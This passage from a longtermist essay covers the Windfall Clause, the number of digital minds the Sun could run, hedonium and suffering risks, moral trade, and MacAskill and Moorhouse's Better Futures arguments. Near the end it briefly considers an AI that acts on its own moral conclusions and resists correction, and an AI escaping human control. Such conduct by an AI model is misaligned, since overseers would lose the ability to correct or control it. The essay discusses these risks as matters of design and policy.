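O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early would be a modest commitment. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, they estimate the expected present cost at about $649 million, although their stated assumptions seem to give about $1.1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash. They also think the clause would be legal in the United States, because courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when issued and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

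In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), companies rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after learning one another's capabilities. This suggests that an early agreement could survive one company pulling ahead. But the result comes from a model, and a real company that came to expect a windfall might regret having signed. If it controlled most of the world's output, it might be able to ignore a court.

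One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs only the agreement of individual companies and can send money across borders. The full report from the Future of Humanity Institute also supports public solutions. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, noting concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few AI companies monopolise the profits.

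Companies could also use accounting tricks or loopholes to avoid paying. *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that differences between English law and the law of Delaware, where many American companies are registered, could make the clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom. High payments might also discourage useful investment. If a company in the top bracket also paid 25% tax on its full profits, an investment that returned 20% would yield only 5%, and the company might decide against investing.

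The most serious limitation for Drexler's purposes is that the clause binds companies but not governments. A state that wanted the windfall could nationalise the company. The clause also distributes money but not power, so recipients would have no way to stop the company from using its remaining wealth against them.

Ammann's 2026 proposal would make it easier for many parties to reach and enforce their own agreements. AI representatives would work out what each party wants and negotiate on its behalf, while secure hardware and tamper-evident sensors would check that everyone kept their promises. Both governments and companies could take part, but they would have to let rivals' sensors into their laboratories and data centres, and a party with a more capable AI representative could still get a better deal.

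## Using the resources to run digital minds, happy or suffering

In Drexler's argument, AI workers are part of the wealth that rivals divide. But if those workers have experiences, their lives can also go well or badly, and they could vastly outnumber humans. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences that matter morally. If a civilisation used most of its energy to run such minds, their experiences would largely determine whether the future was good.

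### How many minds one star could run

The number depends on the power available, how much computation each joule buys, and how much computation a mind needs:

minds = power in watts × operations per joule ÷ operations per second for each mind

Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations per second. If it used the Sun's entire output of 4 × 10^26 watts, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per joule, making it roughly a thousand times as efficient as today's AI chips.

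The amount of computation a mind needs is much less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, starts from the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 connections, and each cell fires perhaps once every one to ten seconds, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. At one to 100 operations per signal, that is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is probably enough to do what the brain does, and sees a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

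| Computer | Operations per second for each mind | Minds the Sun could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10^15 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Bostrom's | 10^21 | 10^21 |
| Bostrom's | 10^17 | 10^25 |
| Bostrom's | 10^15 | 10^27 |
| Bostrom's | 10^13 | 10^29 |

Uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to match a brain could alone change the estimated number of minds by a factor of 100 million. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than 100 billion times the number of people alive today. All the figures assume that a computer able to do what a brain does would also have experiences like ours, an assumption Carlsmith's estimate doesn't address.

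Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, avoids counting operations. He supposes that computers will one day support a mind on 20 watts, as the brain does, and that 1% of the Sun's output is available. That gives about 2 × 10^23 minds. The same method applied to 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth gives nearly 90 trillion, so a huge digital population would not have to wait for industry in space. (Newberry's own figure for Earth is 140 trillion, but he seems to have divided by 12 watts instead of 20.)

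Known physics might allow far more. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is lower at lower temperatures. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System* calculates that a computer as cold as deep space could use the Sun's output to process about 10^49 bits per second. But even if the computer ran half a degree warmer than space, it would need a surface as large as that of a sphere with a radius 20,000 times Earth's distance from the Sun to get rid of its heat. Computers that avoid erasing bits could exceed this limit, as the post's author later acknowledged.

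### Matter arranged for happiness

A digital copy of a human mind would use much of its energy on things like processing vision. Someone who cared only about pleasure could get more of it from the same energy with a simpler design. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012) calls computing hardware "hedonium" if it produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" if it produces as much pain as possible.

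Shulman's argument is for people who judge the future by its total pleasure minus its total pain. If a civilisation that had settled the galaxy spent a "nontrivial portion" of its resources on hedonium, the pleasure in it would outweigh everything else that happened there. The share can be very small. If hedonium yields k times as much pleasure per joule as the civilisation's other activities, it contains most of the pleasure once its share of the energy exceeds

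1 ÷ (1 + k)

A share of 0.1% is enough if k is 1,000, and one millionth is enough if k is a million. Shulman gives no value for k, but he expects computers built for other purposes to matter orders of magnitude less.

On this view, the value of the future is roughly the amount of hedonium minus the amount of dolorium. Shulman expects hedonium to produce as much pleasure per unit of resources as dolorium produces suffering. He thinks evolution explains why our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds, but no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Anyone designing a new mind could ignore that history. Shulman therefore thinks even weak benevolence might make the future good, since that would take only somewhat more hedonium than dolorium.

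Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that someone can notice. But an engineer could build a machine that registered huge numbers of tiny differences, and we might not think it felt much pleasure or pain. Knutsson adds that machines for producing pain could be easier to build than machines for producing pleasure, even if both used the same energy per unit. He is right that the exact equality has little support, but the claim that a small share could dominate needs only a rough comparison. If no comparison is possible, adding up pleasure and pain fails for humans too.

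A commenter on Shulman's post doubts that anyone would make much hedonium, because civilisations that spent energy on it would lose the race for space to those that didn't. But a civilisation could wait to make hedonium until there were no more galaxies to reach. Until then it could expand as fast as its rivals, because the instruction to make hedonium later would add almost nothing to a probe's weight.

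### Why people reject hedonium

Many people who would welcome a galaxy of happy simulated people find hedonium repellent. Some of them think a good life needs friendship, knowledge or achievement as well as pleasure. This is an objection to hedonium, but not to digital minds in general, which could have all of these.

Others object that the minds might all be the same. The most efficient design might be one blissful moment repeated 10^27 times, and if exact copies add no value, all of them together are worth no more than one. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that variety may be part of what makes the future good, and that each additional life might add less of it. A civilisation could make its minds different from one another, and even if that took ten times as much energy per mind, the Sun could still run 10^26 of them. Valuing variety therefore changes which minds to create, but it greatly reduces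 the value of a large population only if new kinds of mind run out or soon stop adding value.

People with satiable values might consider a few billion happy lives enough and care much more about what happens to the people already alive.

### Minds that gain more from each resource

Existing people could face competing claims on resources long before anyone built hedonium. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) defines a "super-beneficiary" as a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such beings "utility monsters" and objected that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to them.

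Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. For example, a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove boredom, or give a mind desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist.

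The best size for a mind is also unlikely to be exactly ours. Many tiny minds would produce the most well-being if well-being grows more slowly than the energy a mind uses, while a few giant minds would if it grows faster. Some of the nine routes apply only under certain theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that most popular theories allow at least one.

The first route on their list is that software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this treats a group as if it were an individual. A billion copies may have a huge combined claim without any of them gaining more from a resource than a human would. Someone who thinks one person's desperate need outweighs any number of small benefits to others could therefore reject the copies' combined claim, but not the claim of a single mind with a far greater need.

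On a person-affecting view, we can avoid the problem because we have no duty to create these minds. But once they exist, they have claims too. Suppose a government shares $10 trillion a year equally among 8 billion people, who get $1,250 each. If 800 billion digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets about $12, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a human. If the digital minds had equal votes, they could also rewrite the property laws.

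Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being loses almost nothing. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output would give each living person 5 trillion watts, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses now. People with satiable values should be very happy with that.

Such a deal may be appealing in advance, but it is hard to enforce once digital minds outnumber and outthink us. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They defend some restrictions on those minds by comparing them to restrictions we would accept on humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would surely limit births, and if people could clone themselves, governments would stop them from using the clones' votes to win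 elections. Designing minds to consent to our privileges is more troubling. Parents try to pass on their values, but few people would approve of genetically engineering children to be loyal.

### The same machines could produce suffering

A computer that could run 10^27 happy minds could run as many miserable ones. "Suffering risks", or s-risks, are risks of far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. The researcher Tobias Baumann distinguishes suffering that someone causes on purpose from suffering that is a by-product of something else.

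Suffering can arise as a by-product, without any ill will. A company might treat digital workers as badly as factory farms treat animals if misery didn't reduce their output. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete old minds and replace them with newer ones, so huge numbers might live very short lives. The essayist Brian Tomasik also worries about detailed simulations that contain suffering creatures, and about settlers spreading wild animals to other planets, where the animals would face hunger, disease and predators.

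Conflict could produce suffering because threats to cause it are useful. If one civilisation cares about the welfare of digital minds, a rival could threaten to torture billions of them unless that civilisation hands over some of its galaxies. A commenter on Shulman's 2012 post argues that this links the best futures to the worst, since such threats work only against someone powerful who cares. Shulman asks in reply whether promises of great pleasure might be just as common. They might be, and a promise has to be kept if it works. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so the danger comes from threats that fail, when the side that made them wants to prove that it was serious.

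Malice is the simplest cause of suffering in digital minds. A sadistic or vengeful ruler who controlled advanced AI could create suffering for its own sake, and the victims might have no way to die.

These possibilities lead some people to prioritise preventing the worst outcomes over expanding into space. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a future civilisation devotes 1% of its resources to hedonium and a 1% chance that it devotes 1% to dolorium. If pleasure and pain have equal weight, expansion does ten times as much good as harm in expectation. If pain has 100 times the weight, expansion does ten times as much harm as good, and is worthwhile only if the chance of dolorium is below 0.1%.

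To explain why pain might deserve much more weight than pleasure, Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering points to the view, associated with Epicurus, that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If that is right, no pleasure could match the worst suffering. Shulman suspects that our intuitions are skewed because nobody has experienced pleasure as intense as hedonium might provide. He suspects that someone who had felt both extremes would give less extra weight to pain, but no one can make that comparison today.

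Taken literally, the heavier weighting of suffering could make human extinction look desirable. Most people who work on s-risks reject that conclusion in practice, partly because cooperating with people who value the future is a better way to prevent suffering than fighting them. The philosopher Émile Torres argues for delaying or avoiding space settlement, because distant civilisations with powerful weapons would be hard to police. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise that most people could support would include measures against the mass production of misery, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

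### If the minds feel nothing

These numbers could all be irrelevant if computers cannot be conscious, because hedonium would then have no value and dolorium would do no harm. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* warns that the easiest way to build machines that seem conscious may produce machines that are not. A civilisation of such unconscious machines could look lively from outside even though none of them felt anything.

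Expected-value reasoning is a poor guide when digital minds might not be conscious. By Newberry's figures, the Sun could support about 2 × 10^19 biological people or 2 × 10^23 digital minds. Someone who wanted to maximize the expected number of happy lives should therefore prefer the digital minds if there were more than a 1-in-10,000 chance that they were conscious. But at those odds, replacing the biological people would almost certainly leave the solar system without any experience.

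Dividing the resources between biological and digital populations would guard against this. So would spending a century on research before filling the galaxies. By Ord's estimate, that delay would put only about one in 50 million of them out of reach. The future could also contain a very large number of lives without digital minds. Newberry considers a sceptic who gives humanity a 1-in-10,000 chance of settling the solar system and no chance of going further, and who expects digital minds to get only a trillionth of its resources. He reports an expected total of 10^28 lives, but his stated inputs seem to give about 10^23, nearly all of them biological. That is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

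Some theories also give moral weight to a being's preferences whether or not it is conscious. On those theories, a machine that felt nothing could still have a claim to resources.

### Choices before the minds exist

The most direct response is to study which systems could be conscious. According to *Digital Minds*, Butlin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that conscious AI could realistically be built soon if the right computations are enough for consciousness. Conscious AI might have little commercial value and remain a curiosity, but some researchers are already copying features that certain theories associate with consciousness to try to make AI more capable.

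In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to estimate how many AI systems might need moral consideration in the coming decades. He uses predictions of how widely people will adopt AI for different purposes, and separately projects chip production and efficiency. He counts systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, so his method can show how urgent the question of moral consideration is, but not whether any of these systems feel anything.

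In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, invited proposals for research on AI sentience. That August, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters. A measure like this is sensible under uncertainty because it inconveniences users very little. Larger concessions need better evidence because, as 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* points out, we could err in more than one direction, by mistreating beings that suffer or by giving up a great deal for machines that do not.

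Governments may legislate before this question is answered. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill expects them to give AI systems some rights soon for ordinary economic reasons, much as companies can sign contracts. He thinks the first decisions could set a precedent for how almost all future beings are treated, since they are likely to be digital. Some existing laws instead restrict AI rights. In 2024, for example, Utah barred its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person.

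A precedent matters over the long term only if later lawmakers keep it, and they can repeal a law like Utah's. Rights would be harder to take back once billions of digital minds had votes or property. MacAskill recommends that major new institutions expire unless lawmakers renew them, and early laws on AI rights could expire the same way. Salib and Goldstein support AI property rights for the sake of human safety, and lawmakers could grant these for a trial period without also granting a right to vote or to make unlimited copies.

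The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, studies how to keep AI systems from making and carrying out threats against one another. One idea, which Baumann has developed, is to give an AI a "surrogate goal". Its designers would make it care about preventing something harmless, such as the existence of platinum spheres of one exact size, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. A rival could then threaten to make spheres instead of torturing minds, and nobody would be hurt if it carried out the threat. This works only if the rival believes that the AI cares about the spheres, and if the rival would gain at least as much from threatening to make them as from threatening torture.

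## Dividing the resources among people with different values

People who disagree about hedonium would also disagree about what to do with a galaxy. One group might fill it with happy digital minds, while another might leave it as a nature reserve. MacAskill's *Better Futures* series asks how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives but goes on disagreeing like this. Two of its essays, written with Fin Moorhouse, argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. They then ask whether people could reach that range by coming to agree about what is good, or by trading with those who disagree.

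### How a happy, free future could fall short

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have ended war and repaired the natural world, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare futures on a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. They define the best feasible future as one so good that only about one future in 10,000 would match it. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a common-sense utopia has a value of 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

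Anyone who thinks the common-sense utopia falls below that line should therefore hope for a coin toss between the best future and extinction rather than for that utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for a gamble doesn't make it right to take one with other people's lives.

Such a pleasant world could be much less valuable than it could have been, in ways its inhabitants wouldn't notice. It might be tiny compared with what was possible, and people who never exist can't object. Digital minds might have much worse lives than they could have, but never object because their designers made them content. People might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

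This worry has some historical support. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, which often weren't obvious even to the victims. Many people believe something comparable is happening now, but they disagree about what it is. An opponent of abortion would point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and an environmentalist would point to the loss of species.

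### One bad factor can ruin the product

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1:

value = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

In MacAskill's collected edition of the series, an example has six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. Raising the five good scores to a perfect 1 would increase the product only to 0.03, while raising the bad score to 0.9 would increase it to 0.64.

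The essay also considers factors that are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score is then 0.5 however many factors there are, but each extra factor halves the expected product. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures have at least half that value.

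The model assumes that doing well on one factor doesn't make success on the others more likely. In practice, wise institutions might improve all of them. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be one-sixth, about five times as high. The model also assumes that the factors multiply. That makes sense for a total utilitarian, who multiplies the number of lives by how good they are. But someone who thinks a lack of diversity would make a happy world only slightly worse has no reason to use a model in which one low score makes the overall value low.

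### Satiable values may be demanding too

For people with linear values, very few possible futures come close to the best one. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible in the reachable universe. Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either if the best use of a galaxy is far better than nearly all other uses. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about what future minds could experience, but a galaxy's matter can be arranged in so many ways that a few could plausibly be much better than the rest.

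MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most ways of making satiable values precise are also demanding, even though such values seem easier to satisfy because a modest amount of good is enough. For example, a view might set a limit on how good the whole universe can be. If the universe is huge and full of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over that small range, the curve relating value to the amount of good is almost a straight line, even if it eventually levels off, so the view behaves like a linear one.

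The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on good, and one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to an equal limit on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose more than half its value if one solar system were miserable and the rest were perfect. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the happy galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

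These difficulties are real for anyone who wants a formula for the value of the universe, but many people with satiable values don't have one. They want good lives for themselves and the people they love, and a future that isn't terrible for anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in a footnote that such a person could consider a wide range of futures nearly ideal, and that most people's values probably don't fit on a numerical scale. So the narrow target is a problem mainly for people who want to rank every possible future.

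### Would people come to agree?

People can deliberately produce things that are unlikely to arise by chance. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether most people with power would similarly work out what makes a future good and then try to bring about such a future.

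People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but this agreement may hide deeper disagreements because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires can both support curing a disease. If they could redesign minds, the first might choose constant bliss with hardly any desires to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start in the same place will still be close together after ten metres in any direction, but may not be after 100 miles.

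Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people will come to agree on values. People who grew up with modern values naturally think history has moved in the right direction. And many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, which chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do.

Superintelligent advisers could clear up factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want their moral advice. Politicians today usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Even a patient adviser might fail to persuade someone whose initial views were too different. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

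Greater wealth might make people more generous, because once they have satisfied their own needs, they can spend the rest on others. So far the evidence for this is poor. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some people may also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as collecting galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves.

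The essay's main argument against agreement applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people who learn them may find them too strange to want to act on. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two utilitarians who care only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

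This argument is about exact agreement, which is necessary only if small differences in values lead to large losses. Rough agreement, for example that nobody should create minds in order to torture them, is much more likely and would rule out some of the worst futures.

### A trade that gives both sides nearly everything

People who continue to disagree can still trade. *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul becomes vegetarian and, in exchange, Greg gives money to an anti-poverty charity. Each thinks the world is better as a result.

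MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to galaxies. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and has no use for anything beyond it. A second group has linear values and wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The first group has 99% of the power and the second has 1%. The numbers here are illustrative. If they divide every one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies in proportion to their power, the second group gets only 1% of what it wants. If the first group instead takes the whole Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both do better:

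| Group | Share of what it wants without trade | Share with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only the Milky Way | 99% | 100% |
| Wants the greatest total | 1% | 99.999999995% |

The deal also works if the first group has only 1% of the power. It can offer its share of the other galaxies, equivalent to about 200 million of them, for the other 99% of the Milky Way.

The example assumes that the first group doesn't mind what happens far away. If that group considered hedonium an abomination, it would want conditions on how the second group used its galaxies. It might also fear a neighbour with 20 billion times its resources, and in Drexler's argument the same fear makes unequal shares dangerous.

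Groups could also trade based on differences other than location. A group that wants to help people alive today could sell its claims on distant galaxies to a more patient group in return for resources now. Groups with different values could also share the same resources. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create minds that have both.

### When trade gains little

Now suppose two groups each own half the galaxies and both have linear values. Each wants as much worship of its own god as possible and sees no value in worship of the other's god. Any galaxy one group gains is one the other loses, and they have nothing else to trade, so each is stuck at 50% of what it wants.

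Two groups that each control half the galaxies could gain from a shared use that both value. If each group considered some form of worship 60% as good as its own, using it everywhere would raise both from 50% to 60% of the value they would get from having all the galaxies to themselves. If each considered it only 40% as good, they would do better to keep their galaxies separate.

A small minority gains even less in absolute terms. If it owns 1% of the galaxies and the shared use is 60% as good for both sides, the best deal the majority would accept raises the minority from 1% to 1.5% of what it wants. In the Milky Way example, trade raised a group with the same share to almost 100%.

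The starting shares of people with linear values therefore matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists' share of everyone with roughly linear preferences will be about ten times their share of the population when the bargaining happens. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists might own about 1% of the distant galaxies after people with satiable values have sold theirs, and even the altruists might not agree with one another. This rough guess suggests that trade alone would not bring most of the universe under any one linear view.

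Trade also requires that people with the right values have some power to begin with. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has them. If ten people chosen at random controlled the world, the chance that any of them had the right values would be only 1%. With 10,000 people in control, at least one almost certainly would. Spreading power widely therefore helps even if nobody knows whose values are right. But a majority could still ban whatever a minority most wanted to create, so the minority needs protection from such bans as well as a vote.

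### How threats can destroy the gains

A group that can trade can also threaten, for example, to torture digital minds unless a rival hands over some galaxies. Whether the rival gives in or refuses, it would probably have preferred that the group making the threat didn't exist.

A simple calculation shows how much damage carried-out threats could do. Let t be the share of resources that people use to carry out threats, and w how much worse a unit of those resources makes the world than an ideal unit makes it better. If all other resources go to ideal uses, then

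net value = (1 − t) − w × t

If threats consume 1% of all resources (t = 1%) and bad things get the same weight as good ones (w = 1), the world keeps 98% of its possible value. If w is 10, it keeps 89%. If w is 100, the total value is slightly below zero, so the future is worse than extinction even though people put 99% of their resources to the best possible use. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones, in which case threats would have to consume at least 9% of all resources to cancel out the good.

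Threats that succeed can do harm without creating any suffering. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Forethought has not studied the question in depth, and researchers have published little about it because they fear that discussing threats could encourage them.

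### Should someone with unusual values seek power?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that gaining as much power as possible is the best plan if agreement is unlikely and trade may fail. They consider a person who has a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold over a lifetime. If people's values never converge, this might raise the value of the future by one part in a million. If humans, aliens and AIs would all tend towards the same values, the person could do as much good by increasing humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000.

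They think most people's best opportunities are in the second kind of world, because the future there is worth much more. The comparison depends heavily on the guess about how much a lifetime's work raises the chance of survival. If it raised the chance by only one in ten million, seeking power would be 100 times as valuable. Most people also couldn't come close to becoming a hundred times as powerful, and if everyone sought power, there would be more of the conflict that makes trade difficult.

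### Aiming for a good position

People who don't know which future is best can try to avoid committing to one too early. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then spend a long time working out what to do with its potential, a stage he called the "long reflection". He later estimated how fast galaxies become unreachable, and at that rate 10,000 years of reflection would lose only one in 500,000 of them.

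A bigger problem is that someone would have to control every probe launcher to make everyone wait. An authority that could do that for 10,000 years might never give up its power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a society could become so afraid of moral error that it stifles the freedom and openness that moral progress needs. And if their argument about convergence is right, people's values might be further apart after the reflection than before it.

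MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, the state of society he would rather aim for than any particular utopia. Viatopia requires that society can still steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and that many moral points of view can flourish in the meantime. This doesn't require everyone to stop and think for centuries. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described a good outcome.

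The value of keeping options open through viatopia depends on how good the safe alternative, locking in a common-sense utopia, would be. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that viatopia has a 30% chance of leading to the best future, a 60% chance of leading to a common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of leading to extinction. Let the best future be worth 1 and extinction 0. If someone values the common-sense utopia at 0.1, viatopia is worth 0.36 to them, so keeping the options open is much better. If they value it at 0.8 instead, viatopia is worth 0.78, and locking in the common-sense utopia now is slightly better.

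Viatopia is also hard to measure. A government could claim to be keeping options open while it entrenched itself, and people who disagree about values may disagree about which options are worth keeping. Steadily fixing today's worst problems may be a more practical guide for many decisions, but it offers little help with irreversible choices.

### Objections to the priority on better futures

The case for prioritizing improving the future over ensuring survival relies on numbers that nobody can measure. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%. Assuming 10%, he calculates that perfecting the future would be 36 times as valuable as guaranteeing survival. With the same chance of survival, the ratio rises to 76 at 5% and to 396 at 1%. Improving the future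 is more valuable in each case, but his changes of mind have moved the ratio by about a factor of ten.

Uncertainty about values makes the comparison harder still. *No Easy Eutopia* asks how to choose between a cautious plan and an ambitious one when we are unsure whether value has limits. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with 5% each for the best future and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the essay's illustrative values give these results:

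| View of value | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

Averaging the three views strongly favours caution, because the last one dominates. But this average treats the difference between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views. Another method, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find at least as plausible, gives the unlimited view much more influence and strongly favours the ambitious plan. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is right, so people who accept their whole argument could still disagree about which plan to follow.

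Some readers object that no set of values is "correct", so the future can't fall short of it. MacAskill replies that the series doesn't depend on moral realism, the view that there are objective facts about value. Someone who rejects realism can still worry that the future will go against the values they would have after careful reflection. This reply answers the objection, but it makes the size of the loss depend on whose values are used to measure it, so a future that wastes nearly everything by one person's standards could be close to perfect by another's.

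Survival may also deserve priority for reasons outside the calculation. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing catastrophes. But he also notes that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average and saving it is less valuable than it first appears.

The EA Forum devoted a week to the series in April 2026 (Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that the essays, by measuring every future as a fraction of the best one, can make a future worth a hundred-thousandth as much sound barren, when it could be a wonderful place to live. For someone with satiable values, that may be reason enough to concentrate on reaching such a future safely.

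### What to do now

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists actions that might help. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined them in depth and that many may be useless or harmful.

One approach is to shape the character of AI systems. Developers can train an AI to accept correction from people, or surround it with safeguards that stop it from doing harm. MacAskill also wants more work on giving it good motives. Leaders will probably rely heavily on AI advice, and an AI with good character would sometimes push back on a selfish plan. Good motives would also matter if AI escaped human control, since even slight concern for people might lead it to spare them.

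He would prefer an AI that is unsure about morality and wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A slightly wrong method of moral reasoning might correct itself, while an AI with slightly wrong fixed values would probably try to preserve them. But an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may resist correction from people who disagree, so this aim can conflict with keeping AI under control. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer predictable models that avoid controversial opinions. Training AI advisers to raise moral questions while leaving decisions to people would gain some of the benefit with less risk.

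A related proposal is to build AI that helps people think, for example by checking facts, making forecasts and helping rivals negotiate. MacAskill suggests an independent agency that would rate models on how well they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. He worries that privacy rules and procurement restrictions will make governments slow to adopt good tools. Donors could also pay for AI research into long-term strategy as soon as models are good enough at it. Better advice would address disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, but for the reasons above it might do little about differences in basic values.

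MacAskill recommends expiry dates for major new institutions, which could keep early mistakes from becoming permanent. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But an expiry date is only useful if someone can enforce it, and an institution that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore its own.

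That makes the governance of the project that builds superintelligence especially important. If AI did more than 99% of the world's work, the board that controlled it could become something close to a world government. MacAskill therefore favours a project run by several countries, or by one country with power spread widely within it. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives them bargaining power while chips are scarce. They and other democracies could increase that power by building data centres and more advanced chip factories before the intelligence explosion begins.

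He also wants the leading country to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments, although a large lead makes it easier for that country to dominate everyone else. He therefore proposes that the leader promise to share power and benefits, since he thinks 80% of a very large total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Like Drexler's argument, this appeals only to a leader whose values are at least partly satiable, and other countries would need a way to enforce the promise after the leader had won.

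## The first country or company to industrialise the solar system

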